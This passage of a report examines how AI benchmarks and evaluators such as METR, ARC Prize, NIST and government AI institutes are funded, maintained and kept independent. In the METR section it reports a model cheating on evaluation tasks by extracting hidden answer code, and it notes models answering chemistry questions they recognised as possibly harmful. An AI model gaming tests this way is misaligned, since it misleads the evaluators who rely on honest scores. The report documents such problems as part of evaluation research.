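A score of 80% on one benchmark is a poor guide to how a model would do on another, and benchmarks saturate quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

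The original set had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

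P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, it should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Real models show a similar pattern, since the tasks they complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time.

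GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long. That 50% is an average, and the chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

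Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any one model's figure, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

The hours depend heavily on the kind of work and who does it. One of the paper's main authors writes in METR (2026) that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. When METR timed people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

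Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and calls the widely shared chart of these results flawed research with "a sheen of rigor". This is a good reason not to read a two-hour horizon as the ability to do two hours of anyone's job. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found a similar rate of improvement on their messier tasks, though models did worse on them overall.

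### What the human comparison runs cost

METR timed its tasks using more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR pays at least $50 an hour, while METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* advertised $100 an hour plus bonuses. At those rates, the hours would cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses, or three to six times as much as HAL's first round of tests. Unlike HAL's costs, these do not recur with each new model.

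Contractors failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others, which Kwa and colleagues say encouraged them to guess, or to give up on hard tasks and move to better-paid ones. By METR's measure, the contractors had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The task-length ratings use only successful attempts, so they probably understate how long hard tasks take, which would make the models' time horizons too low.

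For tasks that nobody completed under test conditions, METR relied on estimates, and the incentive could instead favor longer times. *Bounty*, a METR notice with terms from 2024, offered outside contributors three times the estimated cost of having a person do the task they submitted. At $100 an hour, a ten-hour task would earn $3,000, and reporting 15 hours would raise that to $4,500. One contributor writes in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that both he and the tester he had to recruit earned more if the tester reported more hours. He says he was honest and trusts that the tester was too, but he remains uneasy about the arrangement.

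Only 21 of the original tasks relied on estimates, and moderate errors hardly affect the seven-month trend because it spans such a wide range of task lengths. But the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

### Models outgrow the tasks

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The longer tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

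By February, models had nearly saturated the larger set of tasks too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate for the model from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

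OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
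| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR has not kept up with new releases either. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that, as of 6 October 2026, the last logged update to METR's public list was from 8 May. METR says that one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people check suspicious attempts by hand, and that it may skip some models.

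METR has made harder tests a priority and is designing longer tasks, and it also plans to measure models' abilities in other ways, such as randomised trials. Longer tasks will be expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, so ten such tasks with three successful attempts each would cost at least $240,000 even if nobody failed. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could spare a month.

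Raising the ceiling from 16 hours to 160 would allow for 3.3 doublings. The doubling time on METR's newer tasks is 131 days measured since 2023, or 89 days measured since 2024, so models would reach the new ceiling in 10 to 14 months.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test whether a program can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. In one pair, for example, the change fills an empty green loop with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within two attempts.

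ARC-AGI-1 has public puzzles for practice and two hidden sets of 100 each. The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, so their developers receive the questions, as they did with HELM. It uses the fully private set only for contest entries, which run without internet access. This protects the questions much better, but it excludes the leading closed models, which run on their developers' computers.

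In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. The prizes included $600,000 for an entry that solved 85% of the private puzzles, and winners had to publish their code. Nobody won the grand prize, but six months after the announcement an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o.

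The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the leading models at first scored below 5%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. Models took less than a year to score well on ARC-AGI-2, compared with five years for the first version. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which strictly limited computing, scored only 24%. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. Leading models scored below 1% when it came out.

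*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on ARC. At a cheaper setting, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% for about $20 per puzzle. The run that scored 87.5% used about 172 times as much computing. At the same price per unit of computing, it would have cost $344,000 for 100 puzzles, more than eight times the cost of HAL's first round. The foundation published the difference in computing but initially withheld the cost of the larger run at OpenAI's request.

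OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, but comparing o3 with a model that had not been trained on them would be unfair, for the reason Hardt gives about cramming.

In January 2025, Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea, a company that aims to build general artificial intelligence. Any company with that aim would benefit from seeing the private puzzles, so outsiders have to trust the foundation to keep them from its founders' company as well as from OpenAI and Google.

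### Where the donations come from

METR received its first large grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). It reportedly received about $17 million of the $38 million it shared with RAND. Its other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help.

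The available budget figures for METR come from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an AI-generated profile on a grants website. It lists a 2025 budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million, with no single source providing half or more.

Epoch AI is much more dependent on one donor. The largest grants to the two organisations since 2022 are:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
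|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | General support |
| October 2024 | Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million | Testing models' ability to act autonomously |
| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $8.5 million | General support |
| April 2023 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $6.9 million | General support |
| April 2024 | Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $4.1 million | General support |

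Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the money from donations whose amounts Epoch AI publishes. That figure excludes small gifts, contracts with companies, and a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size.

Very little of the money is earmarked for benchmarks. Besides the $70,000 for improving FrontierMath, Epoch AI lists $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner for a pilot of a new benchmark. General support lets a group decide how much to spend on repairing old tests, which project grants rarely cover. But Epoch AI also studies computing, energy and data centres, so only part of its $22.7 million is for benchmarks.

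### Donors with a stake in AI

Several of these donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. He gave Epoch AI $600,000 and helped found the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported Epoch AI and METR. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Coefficient Giving's main funder, invested in the same round, as did Eric Schmidt. Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle so that any gains go to charity.

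Moskovitz's step reduces his personal conflict of interest, but a charity that holds the shares still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Even so, a donor would gain little by influencing a single score and would risk a scandal that could discredit the whole organisation.

Donors are more likely to influence what gets measured, through their choice of which tests to fund, than to interfere with results. METR aims to give early warning that people could lose control of AI, and its tasks cover the software and research skills most relevant to that risk. Foundations that worry about the risk have good reason to pay for such tests. A group that wanted to test how well models help nurses or translate Swahili might find fewer donors.

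A dominant donor could also end a group's work by losing interest. Epoch AI could protect itself by selling more to companies, but then it would depend more on the developers it tests. It responds by publishing its sponsors and insisting on being free to say what it believes, whoever paid. METR instead relies on a wide range of independent donors, which it says in *Why donate?* keeps its evaluations trustworthy. This protects METR better against one donor's withdrawal than against views or investments that its donors share.

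METR has also tightened its rules on donations from individuals. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

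Staff are harder to keep separate from developers. METR competes with developers for the same researchers, and one of the time horizon paper's authors had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out. Researchers who hope to work at a company may hesitate to embarrass it, though those who have worked on both sides also know better where to look for faults.

### What donations cannot buy

METR uses large amounts of free model access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It could probably pay for much of its ordinary testing itself. An evaluation takes about 1,000 attempts, which would cost around $10,000 at $10 per attempt, the rate for HAL's most expensive GAIA run. Long tasks may cost several times that, but METR's budget is in the millions.

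For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI also gave METR a version without the usual safeguards, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. No outside evaluator can get these without the developer's agreement, no matter how much money donors provide.

In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

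METR's published work shows that it is willing to displease companies that give it access. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at an unusually high rate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised the small sample in a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. These examples do not show whether METR would get the same access after a finding that threatened a major release.

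### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the 2025 conditions for independent testing, and contributed to its new standard, AEF-1, according to METR's *Careers* page. The Forum planned to release the standard at its launch event in San Diego, according to *AI Evaluator Forum* by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco.

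Dave and colleagues' conditions cover access, pay and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest). An evaluator can refuse pay tied to results without anyone's permission. METR goes further and takes no money from AI companies. A ban on results-based pay would change little at Arena because it reportedly charges by the amount of testing.

Access is different because developers have to agree to it. An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't, unless enough evaluators insist on the same terms.

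The field is so small that if every past job, shared donor or free account disqualified an evaluator, few people with the necessary skills would be left. METR and Epoch AI, for example, share donors, and Epoch AI worked on a software engineering benchmark for METR in 2025, so neither would be a fully independent check on the other. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

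## Benchmarks paid for by governments

METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A government could compel access by law, but companies enter the longest-running government tests voluntarily. The US standards agency NIST, which graded the entries in DARPA's contests, started a programme to test text search in 1992 and has tested face recognition software for more than 20 years. The government pays for most of the work, and NIST has no product of its own in the ranking. Britain and the US have since set up institutes to test today's AI models, which is harder.

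### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests grew out of the US Defense Department's work against drug trafficking, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Officials wanted to evaluate government-funded prototypes. NIST now accepts software from companies worldwide.

A company signs an agreement, adapts its software to a published interface so that NIST can run it, and tests it on a validation package. It then encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link. Entry is free, at least under the rules in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*.

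NIST first runs the software on sample images and checks that the output is identical to what the company got on its own machines. It then times the software, runs it on the full set of secret images, and publishes a report. An entry has to complete each step before moving to the next. Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test* lists the kinds of images planned in 2017, including photographs from civil and criminal identity records, news pictures and stills from surveillance cameras.

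The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. If it compares a million pairs of photos of different people and wrongly matches ten, its false match rate is 1 in 100,000. If it also misses 3,000 of a million pairs of the same person, its false non-match rate is 0.3%. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so to compare programs fairly, testers fix one rate and compare the other. Searching a database is harder than checking one pair. At the same false match rate, a search through photos of 100,000 strangers would produce at least one false match about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99999^100,000). NIST tests the two tasks separately.

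Two of NIST's rules would have prevented much of what Singh and colleagues criticised at Arena. In the main tests, NIST accepts one entry from each developer every four months. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) also bars anonymous entries and states that NIST will publish results under developers' names. A company therefore can't enter 27 versions in private and publish only the best score.

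Companies accept these terms because they need the results. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* notes that many public and private contracts expect or require a NIST evaluation. This gives NIST much of the power it would have if the law required companies to take its tests.

NIST has also kept the tests up to date, adding one for detecting morphed photos, which blend two faces so that two people can share a passport. In December 2019 it published a report on how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms differed between demographic groups, as described on NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page. Outsiders can't check the secret images for mistakes, and Truong and colleagues note that NIST often keeps them secret even after a test ends. But NIST sells nothing to the companies it tests, so it is easier to trust with secret data than Scale AI or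 Cognition.

### What TREC was worth

NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began when Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind the common task method, asked NIST researcher Donna Harman to help build a large set of documents for DARPA's own work on search. Harman suggested releasing the documents to everyone and holding a workshop to compare search methods. The first workshop, in 1992, used about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection in common use before TREC.

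A TREC collection consists of documents, queries, and judgements about which documents are relevant to each query. Researchers can reuse it for years. One group ran successive versions of its search system on the 1992 collection and found that results had improved by 20% to 25% a year. The computer scientist Eric Brewer based the early web search engine Inktomi on a formula from a TREC paper.

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the programme's economic value. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, put the benefit at $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent:

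| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Surveyed US organisations | Estimate for all US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
| Costs | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Benefits, discounted to 1991 | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted to 1991 | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Discounting at 7% a year gives less weight to later costs and benefits.

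The researchers valued TREC using contingent valuation, in which people state how much something without a market price is worth to them. Economists also use this method to value clean air. The researchers had first considered asking how much time and money TREC saved, but decided against it because the people they interviewed couldn't say what they would have done without TREC, and some said they would have chosen different research altogether.

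The survey asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their organisation's research. If they said yes, it asked again with a higher amount, and if they said no, with a lower one. The amount was

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X,

where M is the fee for joining a consortium that supplies language data ($20,000 for academics and $200,000 for companies), N is the number of staff working on search, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, V is the yearly cost of one employee (about $146,000), and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P started at 50%. For a company with ten such employees and five years of use, whose respondent could speak for all of them, the first question would be about $4.7 million. A yes would raise P to 70% and the amount to $6.1 million, while a no would lower P to 25% and the amount to $2.8 million.

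The answers could be too high for several reasons. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the first amount can influence where people stop. Nobody had to pay what they said TREC was worth. The researchers recruited respondents partly through TREC's own mailing list, which probably reached many people who already thought highly of it. They also assumed that without TREC no similar programme would have existed through 2009, and they left out the cost of participants' time because some respondents had probably already subtracted it.

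On the other hand, the estimate excludes any benefit to people who use search engines. Respondents' answers implied that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web between 1999 and 2009, but Rowe and colleagues considered this too uncertain to include. Even if the lower ratio were three times too high, TREC would still have paid for itself. The study is good evidence that the programme was worth its cost, but not that it returned $3.35 per dollar rather than $2 or $6.

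TREC cost about $1.5 million a year, roughly as much as a dozen concurrent CAREER awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Universities did some of the work. From 2003 to 2007, Oregon Health & Science University led the work of creating and maintaining TREC's genomics test collections, partly with an NSF grant. NIST supplied the competition, so the university didn't have to build and run one.

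TREC lost its place at the front of the field despite steady funding. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited it with reviving research on search, but said it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s. By then, search companies were working with far larger document collections than TREC offered.

### What carries over to today's AI

Face recognition companies give NIST their software, so the secret test images never leave NIST's computers. Testing a closed AI model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where they may leak. Truong and colleagues describe how Scale AI guards against this by excluding models from its private leaderboards if their developers may already have seen the questions. This protects the first test of a developer's model, but the tester needs new questions for that developer's next model.

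Developers could instead install their models on government computers. That would protect the questions, but the government would need a lot of expensive hardware, and if a model were stolen, the developer's loss would be far greater than the loss from one leaked test. Local installation would also restore NIST's validation step. A tester who reaches a model over the internet can't be sure which version is answering, as HAL's team found with DeepSeek R1.

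These tests also go out of date faster than face recognition tests. NIST can use the same task for decades, matching two photos of a person, and only has to make the images harder. ARC-AGI-2 and METR's enlarged task set were each out of date in less than a year. If a government takes a year to approve and fund a new test, the test could be out of date at launch.

The hardest part of face recognition testing to copy is its clear definition of a right answer. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, and the photographer may know which. But experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer to a chemistry question is dangerous. A government has to decide what a test should measure before it can require the result in its contracts.

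### The US centre

The US body for testing advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name follows an executive order from President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*).

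The centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is about a fifth more than METR's 2025 budget and less than half the grant Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The centre has relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. It also has no legal basis of its own. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a creation of the Commerce Secretary, so a later secretary could presumably reorganise or close it.

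Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials later said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

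The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that companies dislike. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but more money would be little help to the public if the results stayed secret.

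Some publication continues. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Such guidance helps other evaluators design tests, but it doesn't include results for particular models.

The centre also helped to make DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts wrote the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale AI tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Many models recognised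 that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale AI supplied much of the expertise in writing tests. They worked under a cooperative research agreement, which under US law can't include payments from the agency to its partner, so Scale AI presumably covered its own costs. That saved public money, but a data supplier part-owned by Meta now has a role in the government's test of Meta and its rivals. The questions are held out, which is sensible for this subject but means that universities can't reuse them as they reused TREC's collections. The benchmark appeared 20 months after the partnership was announced, which is a long time in AI.

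The face tests and the centre have both been part of NIST, so housing a test there doesn't guarantee stability. A more likely reason for the difference in stability is that many buyers rely on the face test results and would notice if they stopped. The centre's findings could also embarrass some of the country's most valuable companies or delay their products, which gives politicians more reason to interfere.

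### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the US centre. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without legal power to demand access to models, so it too has depended on developers' cooperation. In February 2025 the government renamed it and focused it on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, saying it would not focus on bias. Governments, like foundations, can leave gaps in what gets tested even if they never change a score.

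The institute's most useful contribution to public benchmarks may be Inspect, software it released for free in 2024. Researchers use it to describe a test in three parts: the questions, the steps and tools the model may use, and the scoring rule. They can then run the same test on models from many developers. This saves other groups some of the set-up work that HAL's team had to do itself.

Inspect is also better protected from politics than a testing programme that is kept private, because its code is public. If a future government closed the institute, others could still use and repair the code. TREC's collections have the same advantage. If the US centre closed, researchers would lose any secret tests and unpublished results it had, unless someone released them.

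### Grants and shared computers

Governments also pay for benchmarks indirectly, through research grants. SWE-bench, for example, was probably a by-product of an NSF grant for other research. Cuts to general research budgets can therefore reduce the supply of benchmarks even when spending on AI rises. In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, but that money will not necessarily fund tests of AI, and Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027.

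Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the NSF is also setting up a centre to give researchers wider access to computing power. Shared computers help researchers test open models, but researchers still need money to pay the charges for closed models and to employ an engineer to keep a leaderboard working.

Some governments instead pay outside groups for evaluation work, as the European AI Office does with METR. These contracts keep independent evaluators in business, but a contract to advise a regulator may not produce a test that anyone else can use.

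### Who would test under the proposed US laws

In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to put the US centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

Three broader bills, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would test them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations.

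Government evaluators would not depend on fees from developers, but the government would need enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the US centre has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, since there are only about five leading developers. If the centre spent its entire $10 million on those five, it would have $2 million a year for each.

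Private verifiers' incentives depend on who chooses and pays them. A bipartisan draft from June would have had the US centre license them, according to the Washington Examiner. A verifier would then risk losing its licence if it went easy on a client. But if developers paid the verifiers, METR could not take the work without giving up its rule against money from AI companies, and the work would go to evaluators with looser rules.

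AI developers signed a voluntary agreement with the White House in September 2026, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under the agreement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that hires an auditor can presumably also end the contract, so this arrangement protects auditors less than a licence or a public salary would.

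More mandatory testing would not necessarily produce more public benchmarks. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs evidence about one model, and it has good reason to keep the questions secret so it can reuse them on the next model. It would also compete with universities and non-profits for the same few specialists. Lawmakers could partly offset these effects by requiring testers to publish their methods and results, and to release old questions when it is safe.

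## What the cases share, where they differ, and why good tests are underfunded

| Case | Who pays | Who controls the questions | Who maintains the test | What went wrong | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | A research grant and a company award, then OpenAI | Questions are public | Original team | Unfair tests, contamination | OpenAI screened the tasks, but later stopped using them |
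| HELM and HAL | Foundations, universities, Google, free credits from developers | Questions are mostly public | Volunteers (HELM), Princeton (HAL) | High cost of testing new models | HAL discarded faulty results; HELM added no more |
| Chatbot Arena | Investors and customers, including ranked developers | Visitors write them; Arena holds the data | Arena | Developers tested many versions and published the best score | Rules on matching versions, but no fixed limit on private tests |
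| FrontierMath | OpenAI | Epoch AI, though OpenAI sees most of them | Epoch AI | Undisclosed sponsor, exclusive access, wrong answers | Disclosure, a held-out set, corrected answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Mostly public; the makers hold a private set | The makers | Disputed answers | Payments for error reports, a smaller revised set |
| METR and ARC Prize | Donors | The two groups | The two groups | Models outgrew the tasks | Longer tasks, new puzzles |
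| Government tests | Taxpayers | NIST, the US centre and their partners | The same bodies | Political upheaval and unpublished results at the US centre | A bill to put the centre into law has passed only a committee |

Tests have lasted best when the groups running them have a regular income. Arena has customers, METR has donors and NIST has a public budget, and all three still run tests. SWE-bench and HELM started with money for research projects. OpenAI paid for the main repair of SWE-bench, while nobody has paid to keep HELM's leaderboards current.

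Each source of money also brought its own problems. OpenAI's contract kept its role in FrontierMath secret, Arena gave large developers advantages that small ones lacked, and the US centre is exposed to politics. But wrong answers and unfair tests turned up regardless of who paid, in SWE-bench (a research grant), FrontierMath (a developer) and Humanity's Last Exam (a non-profit and a data supplier). An independent sponsor makes it easier to trust a benchmark maker's motives, but someone still has to pay to have the answers checked.

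Outsiders could check only the public tests. OpenAI audited SWE-bench and FutureHouse audited Humanity's Last Exam without needing anyone's permission, but FrontierMath's errors became known only when Epoch AI reviewed its own problems.

All seven cases are well known, which makes repairs look more common than they are. Most benchmarks never attract a sponsor or a critic, and their faults probably go unfixed.

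### Why makers spend too little

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Such goods tend to be underfunded. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to benchmarks with a simple economic model.

They start with what makes a question useful for ranking AI models. A question that every model gets right can't separate them, and neither can one that every model gets wrong. They write a question's usefulness as

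d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is a curve that peaks when the two are equal. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have got to know the question, for example through contamination.

Esposito and Zhang don't specify the curve. In the simplest version of item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, a question's usefulness is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model answers correctly. Usefulness is highest at p = 50%. It takes about five questions at 95%, or 25 at 99%, to provide as much information as one at 50%. A benchmark therefore loses most of its value well before any model reaches 100%.

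As models improve, test questions have to get harder to stay useful. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write harder ones. The cases fit this loosely. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averaged about $200 per question, while each FrontierCode task took a software maintainer more than 40 hours. But the two tests measure different things, so comparing them is weak evidence of how steeply costs rise.

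The last part of the model explains why good tests are underfunded. Suppose that spending I on a benchmark creates a value V for society, and that its maker receives only a share α of it. Society does best when V − I is largest, but the maker tries to maximize αV − I.

For example, suppose spending I produces value V = 20√I, with both in thousands of dollars. Each extra dollar then adds 10/√I dollars of value, so society should keep spending until this falls to one dollar, at I = 100 ($100,000). A maker who receives a share α = 0.3 of the value gets back 3/√I dollars per extra dollar and stops at I = 9 ($9,000).

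| Maker's share α | Amount the maker invests | Value to society | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 19 |

These numbers are illustrative. Esposito and Zhang give no such figures and list the real value of α as an open question. In this example, the maker who spends 9 still produces half the greatest possible net benefit. The public gets a useful test but misses the checking and upkeep that another 91 would have bought.

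A grant's effect also depends on its form. If a foundation gave this maker a fixed 50 to spend on the test, the maker would add nothing of its own, because each further dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return. If the foundation instead paid 70% of whatever the maker spent, each dollar would cost the maker 30 cents, and it would invest the full 100, of which the foundation would pay 70.

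### The authors' ties to a data supplier

Esposito and Zhang support their claim about scarce experts with pay data from micro1, a data supplier that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After the researchers adjusted for subject, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

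Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Professor Mark Esposito* page. The title page of *The Benchmark Ceiling* gives no affiliation for either author. A data supplier such as micro1 gains if governments and developers believe that expert judgement is scarce. The paper recommends public programmes to recruit and pay elite evaluators, and says current market rates may be too low.

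The pay data would be weak support even without this conflict. It shows that harder tasks pay more per hour, but the 28-point gap is modest, and comparing the top and bottom quarters can't show that costs rise at an increasing rate. The data also covers training and evaluation work in general, not just writing benchmark questions.

Both authors also contributed to *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the wider market. It predicts that 5% to 7% of all labour will eventually go into producing structured human data for AI, including evaluations. Its model assumes that this data loses value as the world changes and that only human labour can replace it, so within the model demand for the work can never disappear. If AI could produce some of the replacement data, the prediction would be too high.

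The argument about underinvestment requires only that a maker receives less than the full value of its test, so it doesn't depend on micro1's data. That premise is plainly true of SWE-bench and probably true even of Arena.

### What citations pay for

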